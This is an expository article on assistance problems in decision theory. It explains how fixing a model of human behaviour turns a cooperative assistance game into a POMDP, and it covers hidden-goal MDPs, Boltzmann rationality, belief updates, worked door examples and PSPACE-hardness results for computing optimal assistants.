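# Assistance as a POMDP against a fixed model of human behavior

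## Assisting someone whose goal is hidden

In decision theory and robotics, an assistance problem is one in which an assistant works toward a person's goal without knowing what it is. The person knows the goal, but the assistant sees only what the person does, and the two succeed or fail together. Software that offers shortcuts to the folder a user is looking for faces this problem, as does a robot that hands blocks to someone building a tower.

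A simple computer game in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) has the same structure. The player starts in the middle of a grid of 49 cells, each with four doors. The player must open a door before walking through it, and the door closes after one time step. At the start, the player learns what to fetch, such as wood, food or gold. The assistant sees the grid and every move but is never told what the player has to fetch. After each of the player's actions, the assistant may open a door. If it opens the one the player wanted, the player saves an action. If it opens a different one, the player opens the right door and loses nothing.

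Fern and colleagues tested two assistants that inferred a player's errand from the player's moves. With twelve computer science students playing, each assistant saved a little over 50% of the players' actions. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25%, and an assistant that knew the errand would have saved 78% (the player always has to open the first door). Watching the player's moves therefore helped a good deal, but less than knowing the goal would have.

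### Decision processes and beliefs

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state depends only on the present state and action. In the door game, a state consists of the player's cell and which door is open, if any, so there are 49 × 5 = 245 states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

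In an MDP the decision-maker always sees the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The decision-maker now has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After every step Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

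b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely and less to the rest, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks different; the other three look alike. Moves go the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. It now assigns a probability of 10% to the first cell and 45% each to the second and fourth. It moves east again and still sees no goal, which raises the probability of the fourth cell to 74%, so the robot can work out roughly where it is from not seeing the goal.

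In an assistance POMDP, the belief summarizes everything in the past that bears on the present state, so an optimal policy needs no other memory. Every action both changes the world and provides evidence, and the planner weighs these effects together, so there is no separate category of information-gathering actions.

The assistant is uncertain about less than the robot is. It can see the grid, the player and the doors. The hidden part of the state is the person's goal, θ, which stays the same for the whole episode. The assistant's belief is therefore a distribution b(θ) over goals, which it updates by watching what the person does. How much it learns from an action depends on how it assumes people with different goals behave. Suppose wood lies to the east and gold to the north, and the assistant initially considers the two goals equally likely. If it assumes that a player who wants wood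 steps east 80% of the time and a player who wants gold does so 20% of the time, one step east raises the probability of wood from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If it assumes 60% and 40% instead, the same two steps raise the probability to only 69%.

### The assistance game

The models so far have a single decision-maker. An assistance game has two. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title and defined it by these parts:

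- a set of world states S;
- two action sets, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴬ for the assistant;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), which depends on both parties' actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, and one reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) for both players;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and goals, and a discount factor γ.

The starting state and the goal are drawn at random from a prior that both the human and the assistant know. Only the human sees the goal. At each step both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The order of moves varies between papers. In the door game the two alternate, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) the human moves first and the assistant replies within the same step.

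The goal θ can be more than a place or an object. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that in a programming task θ could be the set of tests that the finished code has to pass. In their experiments, it is the complete plan of a house in a Minecraft-like world. The assistant can share the person's reward without copying their tastes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches somebody make coffee in the morning should learn to help with the coffee, not to want coffee itself.

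Neither player in this game has an incentive to mislead the other. When they do worse than they could have, it is because the assistant lacks information, one of them chooses badly, or their choices are poorly coordinated.

### Best response and joint optimum

A human policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) gives the probability of each human action in each state for each goal. The assistant's policy πᴬ cannot depend on θ. It depends on the history of states and actions instead, because any part of that history may be evidence about the goal. A pair of policies fixes the expected return

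J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ],

where the expectation runs over the prior, the transitions and both parties' choices.

There are two ways to maximize J. Searching over πᴬ with πᴴ held fixed gives a best response to that human policy. Searching over both policies gives the joint optimum, the pair with the highest expected shared reward. The joint optimum never scores lower than the best response, because the joint search includes every pair in the narrower search. It scores strictly higher whenever the fixed human policy is not part of any optimal pair.

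Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, have a payoff table that makes the difference easy to see. They study teammates who have never worked together before. With two of each party's three actions kept, and with names for them, the table reads:

| | Person keeps to a habit | Person switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant fits the habit** | 25 | 0 |
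| **Assistant switches** | 0 | 40 |

Both parties receive the number in the cell. They do best if both switch, which gives each of them 40. But the person may always keep to the habit, perhaps, as Stone and colleagues suggest, because they doubt that the other side will play its part or don't fully know its payoffs. The assistant's best response is then to fit the habit and take 25, which is 15 less than each would get if both switched. Better inference would not recover any of the 15, because the table contains no hidden goal.

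The shortfall would be easy to remedy if the person adapted. Stone and colleagues also consider a partner who always plays the best reply to the other player's last move. With this partner, the assistant could switch alone, earn 0 for one round, and then earn 40 in every later round. An assistant that assumes the person's habit is permanent has no reason to accept the round that earns 0.

Aiming for the joint optimum is also risky, because the human may not do their part. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent tries for a reward of 8 because it expects the human to take the matching action. The human does something else, and the agent gets 1, the worst possible outcome. In the table above, an assistant that switches alone gets 0 instead of a certain 25.

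If the person switches with probability p, the assistant expects 40p from switching and 25(1 − p) from fitting the habit, so switching is better once p passes 5/13, or about 38%. Either choice can be a best response, depending on the model of the person. A best response can therefore be as bold as the joint plan if the model makes the person likely enough to switch. Real people varied in the door game, where some students followed the same path whatever the assistant did and others changed their route to use the doors it opened.

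### Boltzmann rationality

To compute a best response one needs an actual πᴴ with numbers in it. A common choice takes people to be roughly sensible: they usually pick good actions, sometimes pick slightly worse ones, and rarely pick terrible ones. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses actions with probability

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ)).

Q(s, aᴴ; θ) is the expected total reward from taking aᴴ now and acting well afterwards, and β is a rationality parameter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this formula for their simplest human, and Fern and colleagues use it for their starting guess about a new user. Both groups calculate Q as if the person had no assistant.

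If two actions differ in value by 1, a person with β = 0 picks each half the time. The person picks the better action 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 5. In the limit as β grows, the person picks only optimal actions, choosing evenly among any that tie.

β also determines how quickly the assistant's belief about the goal changes. When β is near 0, the modeled person acts almost at random whatever the goal, so the assistant learns almost nothing from watching. When β is very large, a single step off the best route to the gold leads the assistant to rule out gold, which is a mistake if the person merely wandered. The door-game players did wander, and in a survey afterwards they said they liked the assistant's tolerance of roundabout paths.

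Very large values also cause a less obvious problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a similar parameter in a simulated navigation task, in which a human first demonstrates and a robot then takes over. The robot's regret, the reward it lost by not knowing the true goal, was lowest at an intermediate value. When the robot expected perfect behavior, it predicted the same path for many different goals, so the simulated human had no way to show it which goal was the true one.

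### Where the two formulations come from

Early POMDP assistants were built for particular kinds of help. COACH, for example, prompted people with dementia through washing their hands. It had a single known goal, and the hidden variable was how responsive the person was. In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, that made the goal the hidden state and did not restrict the model to one domain. In their 2014 paper of the same title, they call this model a hidden-goal MDP, or HGMDP. The human's policy is fixed in this model and "need not be optimal in any sense". They describe the person as "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant".

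In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from a different problem, that of machines pursuing a badly specified objective. They proposed a machine that treats the objective as uncertain. They discuss the HGMDP as a close relative that differs in how it treats the person. Fern and colleagues, they write, "model the human as part of the environment", whereas in their own game the human is a second decision-maker, who may for instance accept a slightly worse action because it makes the goal clearer. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both papers with inventing assistance games. Their own method keeps the two-player formulation but trains the assistant as a best response to a fixed human model.

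The best pair of human and assistant policies is, by definition, at least as good as a fixed human policy paired with the assistant's best response to it. The narrower problem of finding that response is still appealing because the best pair is hard to reach. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates two difficulties in reaching it.

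One reason to fix the human policy is computation. Even a one-round game with N goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions has M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of deterministic policies, or 10²⁰ pairs with ten of each. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when the parties play the round repeatedly, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward in every such game, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. With the human policy fixed, the one-round problem is much easier. For each of the ten human actions, the assistant works out its belief about the goal and compares ten replies, which takes 100 expected values in all. Over many steps, a best response is again hard to compute, but the planner doesn't have to search over human policies.

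The other difficulty is coordination, which would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. Someone who has worked out the best pair of policies for the person and the assistant controls only the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their own solution method works as though one could program both parties, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

A fixed human model avoids both difficulties. The assistant plans around how it observes people behaving, or how its designers assume they behave. How much less reward does this simpler formulation earn than a better-coordinated pair would, and how badly does it help people who do not behave as the model predicts?

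## How fixing the human's policy turns assistance into a POMDP

Once the human policy is fixed, only the assistant has decisions to make. The person still acts, but the assistant can treat those actions as chance events with known probabilities, like the 10% of moves that went the wrong way in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor example. The probabilities depend on the goal θ, which the assistant cannot see, so its problem is a POMDP.

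### The construction

Start with an assistance game and a human policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). The POMDP takes its parts from them:

- A state is a pair (s, θ). The assistant sees the world state s but not the goal θ.
- The actions are the assistant's own, Aᴬ.
- The transition function averages over what the person might do. After the assistant's action aᴬ, the probability of going from (s, θ) to (s′, θ) is Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), where the sum runs over the human actions. The probability of going to a different goal is zero.
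- The reward is the average of R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) with the same weights.
- An observation consists of the human action and the new world state.
- The starting distribution P₀ and the discount factor γ stay as they were.

In Kaelbling and colleagues' definition of a POMDP, an observation depends only on the new state and the decision-maker's own action. Some human actions, such as glancing at a shelf, leave no trace in the world, so the state must also store the human's last action to fit this definition exactly.

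The assistant does not observe rewards. In the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a correct block gives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gives −1, so an assistant that saw its rewards could find the house plan by trial and error. Their assistant sees only the states and both parties' actions, so it has to infer from what the person does next whether its own blocks were correct.

Every assistant policy earns the same expected reward in this POMDP as in the game with this particular human, because any sequence of events has the same probability in both. In the game, that probability is the prior probability of the starting state and goal, multiplied at each step by the probabilities of the human's action, the assistant's action and the next state. The POMDP has the same factors but treats the human's action probabilities as part of the environment. An assistant policy is therefore optimal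 for the POMDP exactly when it is a best response to πᴴ. Laidlaw and colleagues call the single-agent problem an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues.

The same construction can be used to build a simulator. To train an assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues sample a house plan at the start of each episode and sample the human's moves from a fixed model. The learning algorithm then doesn't need to handle a second player separately.

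Fixing the human's policy also reduces what the person needs to know. In the full game, both parties know the prior P₀, so either can compute the assistant's belief under a given human policy, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out. Once πᴴ is fixed, only the assistant needs a prior, because the modeled person never has to work out what the assistant believes.

### How the belief changes

The general belief update sums over every state the decision-maker might have been in. Here the assistant saw the old world state, and the goal cannot have changed, so for each θ only one term of the sum survives:

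b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

The last factor is the same for every goal, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. What remains is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

The earlier wood-and-gold example follows this rule. The factors πᴴ multiply over an episode, and only their ratios between goals affect the belief about which goal the human has. A step that is equally likely under both goals leaves that belief unchanged, even if its probability is 0.9.

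The assistant's own action no longer appears in the formula, but it can still affect what the assistant learns by creating a situation in which people with different goals behave differently. For example, a robot that sets out both a mixing bowl and a frying pan learns something about the cook's goal from which one the cook picks up.

The factor T cancels only if the world responds the same way whatever the goal. Fern and colleagues let the transition function depend on the goal, so T stays in the update. They do this partly for convenience, because a designer can then represent a message from the person as an action that changes part of the state, with a result that depends on what the person wants.

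### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues' HGMDP, the hidden-goal MDP, is an assistance POMDP in which only the goal is out of sight. They define it as a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩:

- S is the set of world states and G a finite set of possible goals.
- A contains the person's actions and A′ the assistant's, which typically include doing nothing.
- T(s, g, a, s′) is the probability that action a, by either party, leads from s to s′ when the goal is g.
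- R gives the reward for each combination of state, goal and action.
- π is the person's policy, a distribution over A for each state and goal.
- I_S and I_G are the distributions of the starting state and the goal.

The two parties take turns, one action each, until they reach a final state or run out of time.

An HGMDP is like a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. The assistant starts in one of them at random and cannot tell which. If it could, it would only have to solve that MDP, in which each transition covers both its own action and the person's response.

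This definition includes several simplifying assumptions, such as turn-taking. Fern and colleagues note that either party could take several actions in a row, but their model does not let both act at the same time. They argue that desktop software and smart homes seldom need simultaneous actions, and that designers can often split a parallel task into threads, each with its own assistant. The construction above allows simultaneous actions because its transition function takes both parties' actions as input.

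The person in an HGMDP is also memoryless, choosing actions based only on the current state and goal. A modeler can still represent memory by adding whatever the person is supposed to remember to the state. If the assistant cannot observe what the person remembers, that memory is part of the hidden state, along with the goal. The hidden state can also include other unknown facts about the person. For example, an assistant unsure how reliably someone picks good actions can hold a belief over pairs of a goal and a rationality parameter β, and update it with the same formula.

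The assumption of a known set of goals is harder to drop. The assistant starts with a list, such as every dish a cook might make or every folder a user might open. The list can be very long (Laidlaw and colleagues' game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses), but Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the goals on it. If the cook wants a dish that isn't on the list, the assistant will divide its belief among the listed dishes, whatever the cook does.

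These assumptions let the designer build an assistant without writing a rule for each situation. Given a model of the task and of the person, the planner computes when and how to help, possibly in ways the designer did not foresee. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler solutions built for each of their test problems would have worked.

### An example with two doors

Suppose a person wants to go through one of two doors, A or B, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. At each step the person moves left with probability 0.8 if they want A and 0.3 if they want B. Otherwise they move right. The assistant can open one door, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 for the right door and −1 for the wrong one. It may also wait once, which reduces its reward by c, and watch one more step before choosing.

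The person steps left. The assistant's belief in A becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

Opening A now is worth 0.727 − 0.273 = 0.455. To find the value of waiting, the assistant has to consider both steps that the person might take next. A second step to the left has a probability of 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. It would raise the belief in A to 0.877, and opening A would then be worth 0.753. A step to the right has a probability of 0.336 and would lower the belief in A to 0.432. The assistant would then do better to open B, for an expected 0.135. Waiting is therefore worth

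0.664 × 0.753 + 0.336 × 0.135 − c = 0.545 − c,

so it pays only if c is below 0.091, or exactly 1/11.

Waiting helps only when the second step changes the assistant's choice. An assistant that was going to open A regardless would still expect 0.455, minus the penalty for waiting, because the increases and decreases in its confidence would cancel out on average.

The problem is small enough to solve for every belief at once. Only three plans are worth considering, and each has a definite expected payoff under each goal:

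| Plan | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | At a belief of 0.727 in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A now | 1 | −1 | 0.455 |
| Open B now | −1 | 1 | −0.455 |
| Wait, then open A after a left step and B after a right step | 0.6 − c | 0.4 − c | 0.545 − c |

A plan's value at belief b is b times its payoff under A plus (1 − b) times its payoff under B. This value is a straight line when plotted against b, and the optimal policy uses the plan whose line is highest at the current belief. General POMDP solvers work the same way, with more plans and more goals. If waiting carries no penalty, the third line is highest when the belief in A is between 27.3% and 77.8%. This range narrows as c rises and vanishes when c reaches 0.5.

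If the person's first step had been to the right, the belief in A would have fallen to 22.2%, outside the range. Waiting would then be pointless if it carried any penalty, because B would remain the more likely goal even after a left step. Under this human policy, a right step is stronger evidence than a left one because it multiplies the odds in favor of B by 3.5, while a left step multiplies the odds in favor of A by only 2.7.

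### A person who reacts to the assistant

A person modeled by a fixed policy can still respond to the assistant. Players in the door game walk through doors that the assistant has opened, because the open door is part of the state. The policy can depend on anything else the assistant has done, provided the state records it. Suppose that the person in the two-door example notices the assistant hesitating and makes the next step clearer, moving left with probability 0.9 if they want A and 0.1 if they want B. Waiting is then worth 0.8 − c, and it is worthwhile as long as the penalty c is at most 0.345. The human policy is still fixed, but it gives different probabilities in states where the assistant has waited.

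In the game studied in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2021), a person and a computer agent move through a maze and try to trap one of two fleeing targets between them. One target may look closer but have an escape route that the agent can detect and the person usually can't. The hidden variable is the target the person is after. Unlike a goal in an HGMDP, it can change during the episode, so the transition function must include a rule for how it changes.

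Nakahashi and Yamada compared three such rules. Their "supportive" agent plans as if the person never switches targets. A second agent guides the person explicitly and assumes the person will go for the best target. The third, "implicit guidance" agent assumes the person watches its moves, infers which target it is chasing, and may switch to that one. It therefore has a reason to take a detour that makes its target clear, even though a central path is shorter for both targets. One hundred adults in Japan played five rounds with each agent. The implicit guidance agent led them toward the better target while they still felt they were making their own decisions.

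Even this person reacts only to what the agent does. The modeled person interprets each move with a fixed formula, which assumes that the agent favors moves that bring it closer to its target. If the designers swapped in an agent that usually started in the wrong direction, the modeled person would keep trusting the formula, while real players might stop after a few rounds. A modeler could add that kind of learning by storing past rounds in the state. But no record of past actions can represent a person who responds to the agent's policy itself, such as someone who has read the manual. In the two-door example, a user who knew that the assistant opens A after two left steps could take two left steps whenever they wanted A, whereas the modeled person steps left with the same probabilities whatever rule the assistant follows.

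The POMDP depends on the human's policy being fixed. A planner needs the transition probabilities before it can compare policies, and if the person responded to the assistant's policy, those probabilities would be different for each candidate. Interactive POMDPs can represent two parties who reason endlessly about each other's reasoning. Nakahashi and Yamada decided against using them, partly because people seem to manage only a few rounds of such reasoning.

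Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduce the full two-player game to a POMDP, but at every step the planner must choose both the assistant's action and a map from goals to human actions, such as "left for A, right for B". How a left step changes the assistant's belief about the goal then depends on the map. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this dependence of belief changes on the entire human policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

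### Learning the goal first and acting later

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah said that *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* aimed to explain what made the earlier models of assistance attractive. The paper compares them with reward learning, a more familiar design with two separate modules. One module interacts with a person to estimate the reward function, and this estimate may be a probability distribution over several candidates. The other acts to maximize expected reward under that estimate.

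Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance, which they call two-phase and communicative. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) defines a game as communicative if the human's choice of action does not affect the transitions. For example, the person can answer questions but doesn't move anything in the world. "Two-phase" means that all the communication comes first and the assistant can ask nothing afterwards. The two designs then coincide because the assistant's belief doesn't change once the second phase begins, so the best it can do is maximize expected reward under that belief, as reward learning's second module does.

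Outside this special case, an assistant that plans its learning and acting together can do things that the two modules can't. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and finish the pie according to her answer. If the learning module had to finish before the acting module started, the robot would have to guess the filling or wait until Alice came home to make the crust.

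*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies this kind of waiting in isolation. Its assistant acts from the start but can learn nothing more about the reward function until the human communicates it in full at some later time. Until then, the best behavior balances the reward the assistant expects now against its ability to optimize many possible reward functions later. Making the crust does well on both criteria.

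An integrated assistant can also tell which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot whose only task is to learn its owner's reward function. It asks what time they like dinner, what color they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer is informative about the reward function, but most will never affect what the robot does, and the robot has to consult its own plans to know which ones will. Finally, an integrated assistant can learn from ordinary behavior and help within the same episode. For example, when it sees somebody collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

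Suppose that waiting in the two-door example carries a penalty of 0.05. Before the person's first step, an assistant that always watches one step and then opens the likelier door has an expected value of 0.50. One that always watches two steps chooses better, but it always incurs the penalty, so its expected value is also 0.50. The optimal assistant waits after a left step and acts at once after a right step, which raises the expected value to 0.5225. A learning module could follow the same rule only if it had the doors' rewards and the waiting penalty, which the two-module design gives to the other module.

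Shah and colleagues considered having the modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting, and so on, because people often suggested it. They concluded that it does not work. The acting module would still plan as though its current estimate were final. In the two-door example, it would open A after the first left step even if waiting carried no penalty, because its plan assumes that waiting brings no new information and so has no value.

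This analysis describes what an optimal assistant would do, and Shah says the paper does not ask how to compute one. Three plans were enough for two doors and a single wait, but a plan for a longer episode must include a reply to every possible sequence of human actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the episode's length. The paper also leaves open how to train an optimal assistant. Shah points out that a designer could use human feedback to train either kind of system, since the distinction lies in how the finished system reasons.

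## Why an optimal assistant remains hard to compute

A problem can have a very large number of possible plans and still be easy to solve. The number of routes across a city grows exponentially with their length, yet navigation software quickly finds the shortest one by building it from shorter pieces. An HGMDP also seems to have structure that would make planning easier. The only hidden component of its state, the goal, never changes, and every human action may be evidence about it. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can keep changing while the planner tries to infer it. An assistant that knew the goal would only have to solve an ordinary MDP, for which fast algorithms exist.

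Fixing the human policy also avoids the search for the joint optimum, which is hard even in one-round games. But *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) proves that finding an optimal assistant for an HGMDP is, in the worst case, as hard as solving a general POMDP.

### What "hard" means

Their theorem concerns the problem of deciding whether, given an HGMDP, a number of steps and a target reward, some assistant policy has an expected reward that reaches the target. The number of steps can be at most proportional to the size of the problem's description. Some limit of this kind is necessary because no algorithm can compute exact values for all infinite-horizon POMDPs (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*).

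Complexity theory groups such questions by the resources an algorithm needs as the problems get bigger:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

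Each class includes the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

For general POMDPs, the finite-horizon question is PSPACE-complete. A program can answer it by going through the possible histories one at a time and reusing the same memory, but this may take extremely long. The question is only NP-complete for POMDPs with deterministic actions and observations, but Fern and Tadepalli showed that for HGMDPs it is PSPACE-complete even when the dynamics are deterministic. PSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ PSPACE, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on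 the blog Computational Complexity, described P versus NP as open at that time too.

### Why a deterministic world is not enough

*Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) lists the game Mastermind as an example of a deterministic POMDP. A player tries to find a secret word and learns after each guess how many letters match. The word never changes, and the same guess always gets the same answer for a given word. Each guess therefore divides the remaining words into groups that do not overlap, one for each possible answer, so a plan never needs more branches than there were words at the start. With 8 possible words and 20 guesses, a plan has at most 8 × 20 = 160 decision points. Deciding whether some plan reaches a given target is in NP because such a plan is short enough to write down in full and check.

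A hidden goal is like the secret word, but the answers come from a person, whose behavior is usually modeled as random. "Deterministic dynamics" in the theorem means only that each action has a definite effect on the world. The person may still choose by coin toss at every step, and the tosses need not rule out any goals. After 20 tosses there are about a million possible histories, even with only two goals, and each might require a different reply, so the plan may be far too long to write down.

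If the human policy were also deterministic, the HGMDP would be a deterministic POMDP and the question would again be in NP. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, explain this using "hidden mixtures", where one of several environments is chosen at random at the start and the planner is not told which. A hidden mixture of deterministic POMDPs is itself a deterministic POMDP, so it is no harder than its parts. But the fast algorithms for MDPs do not apply to a hidden mixture of MDPs, such as an HGMDP, because it is generally not an MDP.

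### Turning a formula into an assistance problem

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which have the form

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … ∃xₙ (C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ).

Each variable is true or false, and each clause C joins some of the variables or their negations with "or". You can read the formula as a game in which an opponent sets the "for all" variables and you set the "exists" variables, in the order they appear. The formula is true if you can make every clause true whatever the opponent does. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

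Fern and Tadepalli translate a formula into an HGMDP as follows:

1. Each clause is a possible goal. The person draws one at random and does not reveal it.
2. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables. The person sets the "for all" variables by tossing a fair coin, and the assistant chooses the "exists" variables.
3. Once every variable has a value, the reward is 1 if the person's clause is true and 0 if it is not.

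The target is an expected reward of 1, which is possible only if the assistant never fails. The goal could be any clause and the coins could land in any way, so the assistant has to make every clause true for every setting of the "for all" variables. Such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true. An algorithm that could decide, for every HGMDP, whether some policy reaches the target reward could therefore also decide every quantified formula, and so every problem in PSPACE.

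Take the formula ∀x ∃y with the clauses (x or y) and (not x or not y). The person sets x and the assistant sets y:

| x | y | x or y | not x or not y |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

Both clauses are true whenever x and y differ. An assistant that sees x first can always choose the opposite value for y, so it earns 1 without knowing which clause the person has in mind. If the assistant has to set y first, as in the formula ∃y ∀x, and makes y true, the first clause is true, but the second is true only if the coin makes x false. The expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Making y false gives the same result with the clauses swapped. This second formula is false, and the assistant's best expected reward is below 1.

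The state in this HGMDP consists of which variable comes next and whether the person's clause is true yet. The assistant can see both, so it learns something about the goal along the way, but this information doesn't help it. Once the person's clause is true, there is nothing left to do. Until then, the assistant can rule out the clauses that are already true, but those need no more help.

The older proof that general POMDPs are PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE) has the same structure. As Bovy and colleagues describe it, a clause is picked at the start and hidden from the planner, and the "for all" variables are then set at random. The hidden clause never changes either, so a POMDP can be hard even when its hidden state is fixed. In Fern and Tadepalli's version, the randomness comes from the person instead of the world, so the world is deterministic.

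### Unnatural people and exact targets

The person in the proof chooses by tossing a coin, even when they want (x or y) to be true and could simply set x to true. The coin has the same probabilities under every goal, so the person's choices on their own don't change the assistant's belief about the goal. Fern and colleagues call such problems "quite pathological" compared with those likely to arise in practice, mainly because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. In the door game, by contrast, players usually walk toward what they want, so their moves give evidence about their goals.

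The exact problem remains hard even if the person is more informative. Bovy and colleagues prove that planning is still PSPACE-hard in POMDPs where the planner has a 50% chance of seeing the true state at every step. Their argument carries over to hidden goals. Suppose the person in the formula game names their clause aloud with probability ½ on each turn. After 20 turns, the chance that the assistant has still not heard it is about one in a million. But to get an expected reward of exactly 1, the assistant must succeed even in that case, so it still needs a complete winning strategy for the formula.

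The problem is hard partly because it demands an exact answer. If a formula with 50 clauses and 20 "for all" variables is false, the best assistant may fail for just one clause and one sequence of coin tosses. Its expected reward is then 1/(50 × 2²⁰) below 1, or about one part in 52 million. No user would notice the difference, but the proof relies on the algorithm detecting it. The proof does not rule out a fast way to find a nearly optimal assistant.

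An assistant could also avoid averaging over goals by dropping the prior and looking for the policy with the best result under the least favorable goal. This problem is no easier in the worst case. Brice and colleagues proved that finite-horizon planning for the worst of several possible environments is PSPACE-complete in POMDPs, and according to Bovy and colleagues the same is true when each environment is an ordinary MDP.

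The assistant may then have to randomize as well. In the example with doors A and B, an assistant that acts at once and always opens the same door gets −1 if the person wanted the other one. If it instead tosses a coin to choose the door, it gets an expected 0 for either goal. Brice and colleagues show that with n possible environments, some optimal policy picks at random from at most n deterministic plans.

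### Help that the person can take or leave

Fern and Tadepalli next identified three problems that can arise in an HGMDP. The person may act so badly alone that the actions are poor evidence about the goal, the person may ignore useful help, and the assistant may do harm. Their helper action MDP, or HAMDP, is an HGMDP that rules out all three by assuming that the person is competent, always accepts useful help, and loses nothing when the help is useless.

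A HAMDP has a helper action hᵢ for every human action aᵢ. At each step, the assistant first chooses a helper action hᵢ, which the person sees. Let Π(s, g) be the set of actions the person considers acceptable in state s for goal g. If aᵢ is in this set, the person takes it and both parties receive a reward of 1. Otherwise, the person draws an action from a fixed distribution over the set, and the reward is 0. Only the person's action then changes the world, so a useless hᵢ has no lasting effect.

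The model has no other rewards. The person's own progress toward the goal matters only through Π(s, g), which is meant to contain the actions that are approximately best for a person without an assistant. An assistant that knew the goal could earn a reward of 1 at every step. Any other assistant's regret in an episode is therefore the number of helper actions the person did not accept, which Fern and Tadepalli call mispredictions.

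The door game fits this description, with opening a door as the helper action. Folder shortcuts and autocomplete also fit, at least roughly. Fern and colleagues claim only that a wrong suggestion carries no physical penalty. A user who reads a useless suggestion still loses a little time and attention, and a HAMDP has no term for that loss.

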